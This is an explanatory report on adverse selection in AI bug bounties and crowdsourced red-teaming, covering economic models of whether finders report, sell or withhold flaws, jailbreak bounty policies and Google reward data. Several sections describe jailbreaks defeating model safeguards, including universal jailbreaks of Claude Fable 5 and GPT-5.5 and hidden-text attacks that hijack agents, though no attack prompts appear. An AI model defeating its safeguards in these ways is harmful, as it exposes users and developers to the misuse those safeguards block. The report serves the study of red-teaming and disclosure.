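# Adverse selection in crowdsourced red-teaming and AI bug bounty programs

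## How bug bounties work and where selection enters

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in an organisation's products. The browser maker Netscape coined the term in 1995 and gave its program a starting budget of $50,000. Google launched a program in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. According to Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, many smaller firms joined once the online platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to manage bounties for many clients. AI developers came later. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting routes for AI flaws, lists bounties at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

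A flaw in an AI system can be an ordinary software vulnerability or a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should block. Developers look for jailbreaks partly through crowdsourced red-teaming, in which they invite many outsiders to attack a system, hoping to learn its weaknesses before malicious people do. Finders, meaning anyone outside the developer who looks for flaws, range from hobbyists to people who sell exploits for a living.

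Developers also cite the results as evidence of safety. That inference is only as reliable as the sample of reports, and someone who finds a very valuable flaw may gain more by selling it, publishing it or keeping it than by reporting it. Economists call this kind of problem adverse selection. Because the buyer cannot tell participants or goods apart beforehand, the terms of the deal keep away the ones the buyer most wants.

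### The life of a report

The person who finds a flaw first decides, alone, whether to tell the developer. A finder who is inclined to report it checks whether the program's policy covers the flaw, writes up the steps that reproduce it, and submits the report through a platform, a form or an email address. After that, the developer has almost complete control over the process.

Staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported. Some companies do this themselves, and Wachs notes that others hire HackerOne's employees to manage the whole program. OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports and can reroute them between their two bounty programs (OpenAI, 2026). A valid report of a flaw that someone else reported first, called a duplicate, usually earns nothing. Zrahia (2024), in *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, likens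 this to a tournament because only the first reporter is paid.

Rewards depend on severity, and many programs publish the amount for each level, but each flaw is somewhat different, so the finder cannot be sure how it will be rated. The developer rates the flaw, pays the reward, and later decides whether to allow publication. A platform may moderate a dispute. Publication matters to finders because a public record of having hacked a well-known company can stand in for a formal degree, but firms often refuse to allow it. Rewards are typically modest. Wachs puts the median for a "critical" flaw on HackerOne in 2021 at around $3,000.

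Finders make their one real choice before the validity check, duplicate check, grading and payment, so they have to base it on a guess about how those steps will go.

### Kinds of program

Security bounties pay for conventional vulnerabilities, such as a way into another customer's data. Jailbreak bounties, which pay for defeating a model's safeguards, are much rarer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. About 40 percent of the vendors ran some kind of bounty, and 36 percent had no reporting channel. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and 8 of those excluded them.

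Jailbreak bounties, where they exist, can be narrow. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests) on a system the company had not yet released.

An open program takes reports from anyone, while an invited program takes them only from finders the developer selects or approves, often under a non-disclosure agreement. One company can run both. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company covers some of them in private campaigns that finders apply to join. Unlike these programs, competitions have a closing date and rank their entrants, who attack the same targets for a share of a prize pot.

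### Akerlof's used cars

The standard account of adverse selection is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which uses the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell by looking at it, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price.

*Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) illustrates adverse selection with a market for cars. Buyers value a good car at $2,000 and a lemon at $1,000. Owners will sell a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800, so every sale could benefit both sides. If 40 percent of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, the average falls to $1,500 and owners of good cars withdraw them. Buyers anticipate this and pay only lemon prices for the remaining cars.

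When quality varies continuously, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners sell any car worth less to them than the price *p*. The cars on offer then have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers value each car at one and a half times its quality, so they will pay at most 3*p*/4 for a car priced at *p*. No cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

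In a bounty program, the reward table acts as the single price. The developer commits to it before seeing which flaws finders have found, and each finder compares the reward with an outside option, the best they can get by not reporting. If the value of outside options rises faster with severity than rewards do, finders report minor flaws and withhold severe ones. This does not happen if rewards rise faster, and the theory does not determine which case applies to a given program.

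Moral hazard differs from adverse selection because it concerns what people do once a deal is in place. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) uses the example of a fire policy worth more than the goods it covers, which gives the owner a reason for arson or at least carelessness. The bounty equivalents are a finder who accepts a paid place in an invited program and then hardly tests, and a developer who downgrades a flaw after seeing it. Ordinary self-selection is also different, because people who test on weekends for fun and experts who never heard of the program aren't concealing anything about the flaws they hold. This self-sorting skews the sample, but a program can address it by recruiting the missing experts, whereas it would need to offer better terms to a finder who is withholding a valuable flaw.

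### Where the analogy bends

Unlike a used-car buyer, who cannot judge the car at the moment of sale, a developer can judge a flaw quite well once someone shows it, by running the attack and looking at the result. Autor shows that a free and credible appraisal reverses the lemons result. Owners of above-average paintings get them appraised, which lowers the expected value of the rest, so owners of the next-best paintings do the same, until practically everyone has disclosed. By that logic, the finders with the best flaws would come forward first.

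A finder who shows a buyer a flaw has already given it away. Arrow described this as a paradox in the demand for information: a buyer cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) describes facing this problem as a seller of software exploits, and found that even a vague description can reveal too much. If a finder mentions that a flaw affects every version since a certain release, a buyer can compare that release with the one before it and may find the flaw unaided. The buying programs Miller dealt with wanted the details before making an offer.

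Miller's remedies are awkward. A finder can post a cryptographic fingerprint of the discovery to prove priority, but this earns no money. The two sides can meet in person, where the buyer supplies the software and the seller supplies the exploit. Or the finder can threaten to publish the flaw if cheated, which would destroy its value for both sides. Bounties deal with the paradox by posting prices in advance and relying on reputation. HackerOne displays how quickly each firm responds and how much it pays, and firms that underpay become known for it.

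A posted price also has a drawback. Arrow expected a buyer who cannot inspect information to rely on the average value of information in that class, judged from past experience. A reward table is roughly a list of such averages. Verification would have let each flaw sell at its own price, but Arrow's paradox brings back something close to Akerlof's single price, at least for flaws worth much more than others in their class.

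The analogy with the car market is inexact in other ways too. An unreported flaw stays open to attack, whereas an unsold car harms nobody. A developer can refuse to pay for a worthless report, so it loses the time spent on triage, while the buyer of a bad car loses the purchase price. Miller also warned that a flaw's value can fall from very high to almost nothing in an instant when another finder or the developer announces it. This gives the holder a reason to hurry that the owner of a good car doesn't have.

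### Jailbreaks as things to report

Most bounty practice developed around software and suits jailbreaks poorly, most obviously because jailbreaks are harder to patch. A programmer can often fix a software bug by rewriting the faulty lines, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned from data, so there are no faulty lines to correct. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google warned that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" and OpenAI excluded some AI issues because they "cannot be fixed directly".

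Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix for one jailbreak. After researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model released that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Because a fix like this makes the model somewhat worse for every user, a developer has some reason to decide that a given jailbreak does not merit one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) raised the possibility of paying for reports of flaws with no ready fix, on the grounds that accurate documentation is useful to people who rely on a system.

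AI flaws are also harder to reproduce. The same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and Piao and colleagues counted five vendors that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. OpenAI requires a success rate of at least 50 percent for attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent. An attack that works 40 percent of the time doesn't qualify, even though an attacker who tried it ten times could expect four successes.

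Researchers also have to prove how severe a finding is. Software vulnerabilities have a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in mid-2026, when Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak's grade can change as existing tools change. In Anthropic's illustration, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score zero today, when every scanner detects it.

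A finder holding a jailbreak therefore cannot easily predict its grade, which may fall while they wait. Under the draft, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets full marks. If a program paid strictly by this scale, it would pay reporters less for keeping a technique confidential.

### How a flaw goes missing

A flaw can exist and still leave no trace among a developer's findings, the flaws that finders have reported to it. It can happen in at least seven ways:

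- Nobody looks for it. The program excludes that type of flaw, or the people able to find it spend their time elsewhere.
- Someone finds it and keeps it, for private use or in the hope of a better offer.
- Someone sells it. Zrahia distinguishes a legal "white" market that leads to repairs, an illegal "black" one, and a "grey" one that is lawful but anonymous and may serve attackers.
- Someone publishes it. The developer learns of it along with everybody else, and may dispute it. Kovacs, writing for SecurityWeek, described a claimed Fable 5 jailbreak that Anthropic dismissed because some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest held only public information.
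- Someone takes it to another body, such as a government agency. The flaw may reach the developer eventually, but outside the bounty's count.
- The finder reports it and triage turns it down, as out of scope, unreliable or harmless.
- Other reports crowd it out. A finder who expects to lose the race to a duplicate, or to wait months in a queue, may not bother to write it up.

Adverse selection in the strict sense covers the flaws that finders keep, sell, publish or take elsewhere because the program's terms are worse than the alternative. The developer itself causes the losses from scope and triage. In all seven cases, the record looks the same because the flaw is missing from it.

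### Reading "no universal jailbreak found"

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing" (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also covers internal red-teaming and tests by outside bodies, and concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

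Hours are a poor measure of testing effort because so much depends on who does the testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares two results. By January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences had survived 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, though testers did find narrower ones. In April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These were different systems, so the second result does not refute the first. Fable 5 is a closer comparison. According to CNAS, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. At the end of June, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it apparently did not count the institute's jailbreak as one.

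How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on *s*, the chance that a universal jailbreak, if one existed, would have been recorded. This chance is the product of the chances that someone finds the jailbreak, that the finder reports it, and that triage accepts the report. If a reader starts at even odds that such a jailbreak exists, the probability after a clean result is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). With *s* at 90 percent, the probability falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Now suppose one tester is certain to find any such jailbreak but has only a 25 percent chance of reporting it. Then *s* cannot exceed 25 percent, so the probability is still at least 43 percent, and more testing by the same person would not lower it.

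It would help if several people found the same flaw. With five independent finders, each with that one-in-four chance of reporting, the probability that at least one reports it is 76 percent, and the reader's remaining doubt drops to 19 percent. Miller cites studies showing that the likelihood of rediscovery in software is well above trivial. But independence is a strong assumption. Finders who face the same poor terms may all stay away, and only a handful of people may be able to find a universal jailbreak against a well-defended model.

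## Models of when a finder reports, waits or sells

A finder who holds a flaw and weighs up the payoffs will report it when

*q* × *b* + *r* − *c* > *v*

Here *q* is the chance that triage accepts the report, *b* is the bounty, *r* is the cash the finder would give up to get the credit, *c* is the cost of reporting and *v* is the value of the outside option. The cost covers the hours spent writing up the flaw and any legal risk. Every term except *q* is measured in money.

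The chance of acceptance matters as much as the size of the bounty. A $50,000 reward with a 50% chance of acceptance is worth the same, on average, as a guaranteed $25,000. If a developer doubles its rewards but accepts half as many reports, the average payment per report stays the same.

The outside option is the hardest term to measure because it differs between holders. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw has no intrinsic price and is worth what a specific buyer expects to gain from lasting access, minus costs such as discovery, upkeep and the risk that the flaw is exposed or that someone else finds it. A finder who knows no such buyer, or refuses to deal with one, has a low outside option even if the flaw is powerful.

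### What a flat bounty buys

In a hypothetical case, ten finders hold one flaw each. The outside option is worth nothing to six of them, and $10,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $200,000 to the other four, a total of $300,000. Triage accepts every report, and reputation and reporting costs do not matter.

| Flat bounty | Flaws reported | Share of total outside value | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 7 of 10 | 3% | $175,000 |
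| $50,000 | 8 of 10 | 13% | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 9 of 10 | 33% | $900,000 |
| Just over $200,000 | 10 of 10 | 100% | Just over $2 million |

A fourfold increase in pay brings in only two more flaws but raises the reported share of outside value tenfold, so a developer that only counts reports might wrongly conclude that pay hardly matters. Two-thirds of the outside value is still unreported. The last flaws are expensive because every raise also goes to the finders who would have reported for less. The eighth flaw adds $225,000 to the bill, the ninth $500,000 and the tenth more than $1.1 million.

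A flaw's outside value can differ from the harm it could do. A flaw worth nothing to a hobbyist may be as dangerous as the one worth $200,000 to somebody with a buyer. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) gives the example of attackers who take down a website, which does a lot of damage but earns them little. The 33 percent in the table therefore measures how much temptation the bounty has outbid, and the share of danger it has removed could be higher or lower.

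### One price for every finder

Zhou and Hui (2026) analyse the same difficulty in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, using a full model in which a developer and many finders search for a single flaw. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for the difficulty of the search. A finder who finds the flaw first reports it if the bounty is at least as large as the gain from misusing it. This is the reporting condition when a report is certain to be accepted, with reputation and the cost of reporting left out.

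The bounty sorts finders into three groups:

- Recruits would not have searched without a bounty, because misuse is worth too little to them.
- Switchers would have searched and attacked, but the bounty now pays them at least as much.
- Committed attackers can earn more than the bounty, so they attack anyway.

The developer gains from switchers because it pays a bounty instead of suffering an attack, a benefit that Zhou and Hui call attack diversion. In one of their illustrations, an attack costs the developer 210,000 and a switcher could make 150,000 from it. A bounty of 150,000 therefore saves the developer 60,000 whenever a switcher finds the flaw first. The other benefit, protection delegation, comes from recruits and switchers doing part of the searching. The more they search, the less likely a committed attacker is to find the flaw first.

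But more recruits can make a program less attractive to the developer. They compete with switchers for the same bounty, and the developer must pay them the switchers' price for a flaw they would never have misused. Zhou and Hui show that a program is sure to pay off if the switchers' share of all switchers and recruits, multiplied by the loss from an attack, is at least what a switcher could earn by misuse. With 20 switchers and the figures above, this holds for up to eight recruits. With more than eight, the program may lose money unless outsiders are much better than the developer at finding flaws.

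A developer may cut the bounty when the crowd is large. In the model, when misuse pays well, the developer profits most by matching the switchers' price while recruits are few and offering less once they are numerous. If outsiders are also inefficient searchers, the best bounty can fall straight to zero. The switchers then go back to attacking, even though the developer would lose less by paying them than from the attack. Zhou and Hui connect this to complaints about low pay, noting that Uber paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it while the top reward on its public program was $10,000.

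For a given bounty, recruiting more finders always makes the system safer in the model because it makes it harder for attackers to be first, but the extra finders may not be worth the cost to the firm. Zhou and Hui suggest that an organisation more concerned with security than profit should welcome as many finders as possible. They cite the US Department of Defense, which invited finders from several platforms to its "Hack the Pentagon" program.

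A program can replace the single price with several reward levels, paying more for work that casual finders are unlikely to do. Apple's program, for instance, paid at most half the maximum for a basic demonstration without a working exploit. But Zhou and Hui solve their model for a single reward and leave the design of several levels to later research.

Their extensions deal with the cost term in the reporting condition. Safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban finders who test in good faith, lowers the cost of reporting. Wording so broad that it also shields people who misuse a flaw lowers the cost of attacking too, which can leave the firm worse off. Amazon limits this risk by requiring testers to include account information in their traffic. Penalties for duplicate reports can also hurt a developer that depends on finders to search, because finders spend more time checking reports and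 less time searching.

### Racing attackers to the same flaw

A bounty can also change how hard people search. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a race between experts, who can find severe and minor flaws, non-experts, who can find only minor ones, and malicious hackers, who look only for severe ones. The developer announces its bounties, and then everyone chooses how much effort to put in. Their payoffs are:

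- Expert: *K* × *P* × (*b* + *r*) + *K*′ × *P*′ × *b*′ − cost of effort
- Non-expert: *K*′ × *P*′ × *b*′ − cost of effort
- Malicious hacker: *K* × *P* × *W* − cost of effort

*K* is the probability that a severe flaw remains in the released product, *P* is a given expert's or attacker's chance of finding it first, and *W* is what an attacker expects to earn from it. The primed letters are the same quantities for minor flaws, which earn no reputation. Costs rise with the square of effort. For severe flaws, *P* starts at an equal share for each expert and attacker, and rises or falls as that person works more or less than the average rival.

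In the case Gal-Or and colleagues treat as typical, experts ignore minor flaws. Their effort on severe flaws rises in proportion to their reward, *b* + *r*, while the attackers' effort depends on *W* and not on the bounty. A higher bounty for severe flaws therefore reduces the attackers' success only by making the experts work harder. With five experts, five attackers, a severe flaw certain to be present, and *W* divided by the attackers' cost factor equal to 8 in the model's units, an attacker finds the flaw first 72 percent of the time if experts get no reward. This falls to 61 percent when the experts' reward divided by their own cost factor is 4, and to 50 percent when it is 8.

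In Kannan and Telang's earlier model, which has one well-meaning finder and one attacker, the attacker puts in less effort as the finder's pay rises. With the values they use in a chart, raising the payment from zero to 20 units cuts the attacker's effort by about a fifth and lowers the attacker's chance of being first from 7.3 to 4.6 percent. In Zhou and Hui's model, by contrast, committed attackers sometimes search harder after a program opens. The developer searches less once outsiders are doing some of the searching, so if the program recruits few of them, attackers face less competition than before.

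The models differ on whether attackers respond to a bounty by working less, the same or more. In all of them, a bounty makes attackers win less often, but largely because the models assume that everybody is looking for the same flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues also assume that somebody always finds it, so any increase in the experts' chances must reduce the attackers'.

In the Gal-Or model, the bounty that maximises the developer's profit rises by less than the attackers' payoff, *W*. If experts and attackers have equal effort costs, the best bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of *W* or of loss from a breach, and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of reputation. Experts in this model never sell, so the developer loses nothing when the bounty rises more slowly than *W*. If they could sell at the attackers' price, the bounty would fall behind what they could earn by selling as flaws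 became more valuable, unless the developer's own losses grew at least as fast.

### Who enters and who gives up

In the basic race model, the number of experts is fixed. In an extension, Gal-Or and colleagues let experts differ in skill and assume that their outside options improve with skill. Experts then join only if their skill is below a cutoff, and a higher bounty raises that cutoff. A low bounty therefore keeps the most skilled experts out, much as a low price keeps the best cars off the market in Akerlof's model. Higher pay improves results by increasing the effort of existing participants and by drawing in more skilled ones.

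A developer that cut its bounty might still receive plenty of reports while losing its most skilled finders. The extension accounts for this loss, which the basic model leaves out.

A program can also admit too many experts. In the basic model, each expert's effort falls as the number of rivals rises, because the chance of winning shrinks. Gal-Or and colleagues therefore find that an invited program should have fewer experts than there are attackers. Their formula gives about 5 experts for 10 attackers and about 50 for 100. They add that many low-quality reports, some of them automated, would strengthen the case for restricting entry. But the calculation treats experts as identical, so it ignores the risk of excluding someone with a unique skill, which may be the larger concern for unusual flaws.

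Strong rivals also lead weaker ones to put in less effort, which economists call the discouragement effect. Suppose two finders compete for a prize of 100, each with a chance of winning equal to their share of total effort. If effort costs both of them 1 per unit, each puts in 25 units, wins half the time and makes an average profit of 25. If better tools then cut one finder's cost of effort by three-quarters, that finder puts in 64 units. The other cuts back to 16, wins one time in five and makes an average profit of 4. If learning the system costs more than 4, the weaker finder does better to stay out.

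Both finders spend less than before, 16 each instead of 25. The stronger finder can search more for less money, and neither has to strain when the contest is lopsided.

Zhou and Hui find a similar pattern among attackers, who generally search less as the number of recruits grows. But an attacker who already has a better than even chance of winning searches harder. Zhou and Hui suggest that a firm with a strong security team might publicise how many people are searching, to deter others. This makes sense only if the firm mainly wants to divert attacks and doesn't need the extra searching.

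Discouragement removes weaker finders and leaves the experts, which is the opposite of the lemons problem. Losing the weaker finders does no harm if they would have found the same flaws more slowly, but the program may miss flaws if they would have looked where the experts don't.

### Waiting for a better price

A finder who intends to report a flaw may still wait for a larger reward. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) examines a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Schechter for a reward that grows until someone claims it and then resets to a minimum. A finder who waits can earn more under this scheme, but gets nothing if another tester reports the same flaw first.

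Suppose the reward for a flaw grows by *g* dollars a day, and each day there is a probability *h* that somebody else reports the same flaw. Waiting one more day gains the finder about *g* but carries a probability *h* of losing the whole reward, so it is worth waiting until the reward reaches roughly *g*/*h*. If the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 a day, and *h* is 0.5 percent, the finder waits 100 days, until the reward reaches $200. During that time the flaw stays open to attack, and there is a 39 percent chance that somebody else reports it first. If *h* is 2 percent, the finder should report immediately.

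Flaws that few people can find have the lowest *h*, so their finders have the most reason to wait. With a rising reward, finders therefore report common flaws early and rare ones late. However, a report of any other flaw resets the reward to its minimum, which gives a finder reason to report before a reset or, after one, to wait until the reward has recovered.

Ozment points out that a tester who misses the reward in one round can claim it in the next. The same reasoning applies to competitions. If a standing bounty pays $25,000 today and a contest in three months will pay $100,000 for the same flaw, a finder who cares only about the average payoff should wait if the flaw has more than a 25 percent chance of surviving until then. A rival's report or a routine update by the developer could destroy its value. Ozment's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often people save flaws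 for contests.

Testers could also agree not to report until the price reaches some minimum. Ozment's main defence is to keep the number of testers secret. A group that doesn't know who else is searching can't be sure of controlling the price, and it has trouble identifying and punishing a member who breaks the agreement.

Schechter wanted the growing reward to measure security as well as to buy flaws. If a reward of $1,000 goes unclaimed, the developer can argue that breaking the product costs more than $1,000. Ozment accepts this as an approximation, but notes that such a market would miss flaws that testers exploit themselves and flaws worth more on the black market than the reward. An unclaimed reward could therefore mean that nobody found a flaw or that someone found one and didn't report it, and the same is true of a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak.

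### Brokers, auctions and bets on failure

A finder may also be able to sell to buyers other than the developer. In *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006), Böhme compared four types of market: bug challenges (which include bounties), brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance. The paper compares them because people were using the term "vulnerability market" for very different things.

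A broker buys reports of flaws from finders and shares them only with paying subscribers. According to a passage quoted by the blog Financial Cryptography (2006), an annual subscription cost more than ten times the reward for a report. Kannan and Telang compare such a broker with a CERT (Computer Emergency Response Team), a public body that takes voluntary reports, pays nothing for them and warns everyone.

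"Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again" finds that an unregulated broker, which buys flaws from finders and warns only its subscribers, almost always leaves users worse off than a public computer emergency response team (CERT) does. In the model, the broker protects its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, because the danger to everyone else gives them a reason to subscribe. This can leave users worse off than having no market at all, even when nobody reports to the CERT voluntarily. Banning leaks helps, but the regulated broker does better than the CERT only under some conditions. A publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone always does better than the broker.

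This result depends on the broker having no competitors and no legal liability for leaking. It also applies only to brokers that sell protection, because someone who buys a flaw to use it wants to keep it secret and so has no incentive to leak it. For bounties, the result still implies that paying for flaws does good only if the buyer then protects everybody.

Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay out if a specified security event happens, such as someone breaking a given product by a given date. Their prices could reveal what people privately believe about a product without anyone disclosing a flaw, which would avoid Arrow's paradox. A finder who secretly held a serious flaw could buy contracts that pay if the product fails, and others could take the rising price as a warning. But the finder would then profit from a failure and have a reason to cause one. Insurance also provides a price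 signal, since an insurer can charge more to cover a product it considers weak, but it pays nobody to report a flaw.

A finder can sometimes both report a flaw and sell it. Ozment describes a tester who reports a flaw, collects the reward and then sells the flaw to attackers before the developer fixes it. He proposes withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the fix. This deters resale only when the withheld part exceeds the resale price, and a finder could lose money because someone else leaked the flaw.

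### Risk, loyalty and separate flaws

These models treat finders as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Ozment defended this assumption by saying that no information suggested otherwise. The assumption matters a good deal for people who depend on the income. For example, a finder might have to choose between a $50,000 bounty with even odds of acceptance and a guaranteed sale for $20,000. The bounty is worth $25,000 on average, so a risk-neutral finder reports. If the finder's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of income, a common textbook way to represent caution, the bounty is worth only as much as a guaranteed $12,500, so this finder sells.

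A cautious finder leans towards whichever route is more predictable. That is not always selling, since the buyer may refuse to pay and the sale may be illegal. A developer could therefore attract more reports by making its grading and payment more reliable, without raising the average reward. In a risk-neutral model, this change would have no effect because finders consider only the average payoff.

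A more serious limitation for studying adverse selection is that these models treat a finder's loyalty as fixed. Gal-Or and colleagues fix each person's type for the whole game. Experts report, malicious hackers attack, and anyone who joins the program obeys its disclosure rules. Kannan and Telang likewise assume a well-meaning finder who never misuses a flaw. No one who finds a flaw in these models weighs the bounty against a sale, so the reporting condition never affects what they do. Pay affects who searches and how hard, but it cannot persuade a finder to report a flaw instead of selling it.

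Of these models, Zhou and Hui's comes closest to the choice that matters here because it lets finders change sides, though only for money. All finders in the model have the same search costs, so it cannot represent a rare expert. The developer also knows how many finders have each outside value, though not any individual finder's value. A real developer knows much less, and would struggle to tell whether raising the bounty slightly would persuade more finders to switch or only pay more to those who already had.

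The assumption that both sides race for the same flaws affects the results most directly. If attackers would have found only one in five of the flaws reported for a bounty, the other four-fifths of reports may still be useful, but they don't deprive attackers of anything. The benefit of a higher bounty depends on this overlap, which none of the models estimates.

Jailbreaks fit the assumption even less well. In Zhou and Hui's model, the developer fixes the flaw as soon as it learns of it, which leaves nothing to attack. But a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave other ways to get the same forbidden output, so an attacker who loses one race can start another. Gal-Or and colleagues assume a single winner partly because an attack tends to alert the developer, which then fixes the flaw so that no one else can use it. Someone who uses a jailbreak quietly may not alert the developer, though,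 and several people could use the same one for months without any of them being worse off.

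## Program data on how finders respond to pay and access

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010, but the increase depended on the target. The reward for a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers rose from $31,337 to $75,000 in an ordinary Google application, but was still between $1,337 and $5,000 in a low-priority one. Because the change was large and happened on a known date, it is among the best available tests of how finders respond to pay.

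The program accepted about 35 findings a month in the 18 months before the raise and about 48 a month in the six months after it, excluding duplicates and work done for grants or special events. The usual measure of this response is the supply elasticity, the percentage change in findings for each one percent change in reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, for example, a developer that doubled its rewards would receive about 20 percent more findings.

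### What Google's raise bought

Google's staff label findings by the tier of the target and the severity of the attack. Tiers run from Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact, down to Tier 3. Staff also mark reports of exceptional quality, which are often novel, as high merit. A finding can fall into more than one category, so the rows below do not sum to the total.

| Type of finding | Average increase per month | Supply elasticity | 95 percent interval |
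|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

Finders as a whole barely responded to the raise, but findings in the most sensitive products (Tier 0) increased tenfold, from one every three months to more than three a month. The interval for Tier 0 is very wide because the counts are small. The monthly averages imply about six findings in the 18 months before the raise and 20 in the six months after it. High-merit reports went from about 27 in the first period to 34 in the shorter second period, so their monthly rate also increased greatly.

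The elasticities are based on the average amount Google paid per finding, which rose 124 percent for Tier 0, from $7,417 to $16,626. The posted maximum rose 222 percent, and using that increase gives an elasticity of about 4 instead of 7.24. The response is strong by either measure, but 7.24 is too imprecise for another program to use to set its budget.

Severe findings became more frequent, but their share of all findings showed no statistically significant change, and their elasticity was about as low as that of findings in general. The evidence that higher pay brought in the more dangerous flaws is therefore much stronger if danger means a sensitive target than if it means a damaging attack.

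For comparison, two other Google programs did not raise their rewards in July 2024. Their combined findings went from 14.9 a month to 16.5, with no statistically significant change for any type of finding. This makes it less likely that finders were just giving Google more attention overall. But the average payment in these programs still rose by 76 percent. Average payments evidently depend on bonuses and the mix of flaws as well as the posted rates, which is another reason to treat the elasticities as rough.

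### Testing for a break in July 2024

Comparing averages before and after a raise can mislead if findings were already increasing. A regression discontinuity design accounts for this trend by fitting one straight line to the monthly counts before the raise and another to the counts after it. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the time of the raise. The method assumes that, without the raise, the counts would have continued smoothly through July.

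Total findings rose by an estimated 13 a month, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6, so the true effect could be zero. Tier 0 findings rose by about two a month, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large.

Hard flaws can take months to find, so their count may not jump immediately after the change. A related method, the regression kink design, tests whether the count starts to climb faster. The monthly count of high-merit reports did not clearly jump in July, but it then grew by about 1.2 more each month than it had before. The count of Tier 0 findings also began to climb faster, by about 0.5 a month. Neither method shows a clear effect for high-severity flaws.

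### Productive newcomers and redirected veterans

The number of people reporting to Google for the first time did not rise significantly after Google raised its rewards. But a small group of very productive newcomers arrived, and they found more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The increase did not come from one exceptional person. Newcomers also contributed a larger share of all findings than in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023.

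Veterans (people who had reported to the program before) found fewer flaws in total than they had earlier. Some decline is normal in any period because finders leave or run out of ideas. But veterans accounted for much of the increase in high-value findings, so the raise seems to have shifted their attention to harder targets.

This fits the division between experts and non-experts in Gal-Or and colleagues' model. Someone who stumbles on a flaw while using a Google product needs a reward large enough to justify writing it up, but raising it further changes little. People who earn a living from bounties choose each week where to search, so a tripled reward gives them a good reason to change targets.

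In this case, higher pay improved the mix of findings mainly by changing what skilled people worked on. It did not dilute the skilled finders with many casual ones, nor did it clearly drive the casual ones away. The productive newcomers may have been more skilled than their predecessors, worked harder because the pay was better, or moved over from other companies' programs. Google's data do not cover what the newcomers did elsewhere, so the data cannot be used to separate these explanations. If the newcomers came from other programs, part of Google's gain was a loss for those programs.

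### How far the raise explains the increase

Google complicated the test in October 2024 by launching a separate program for its Cloud products, with rewards similar to the new, higher ones. Cloud flaws had made up roughly 40 percent of the main program's findings, and the launch brought its own publicity. The figures above include Cloud findings from both programs. Excluding Cloud findings leaves 500 findings from 266 finders and no overall increase, but Tier 0 and high-merit findings still increase.

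A large grant that Google offered in December 2024 drew a small group of top finders away from ordinary bounty work, so the increase excluding Cloud findings might have been larger without it.

The number of undiscovered flaws also changes as a company releases new code, and nobody measured it here, so an increase in Tier 0 findings could partly reflect an increase in Tier 0 flaws. Prices elsewhere also matter. Google's main competitors apparently made no major changes to their rewards during the period, but nobody could check this for every rival program or private buyer.

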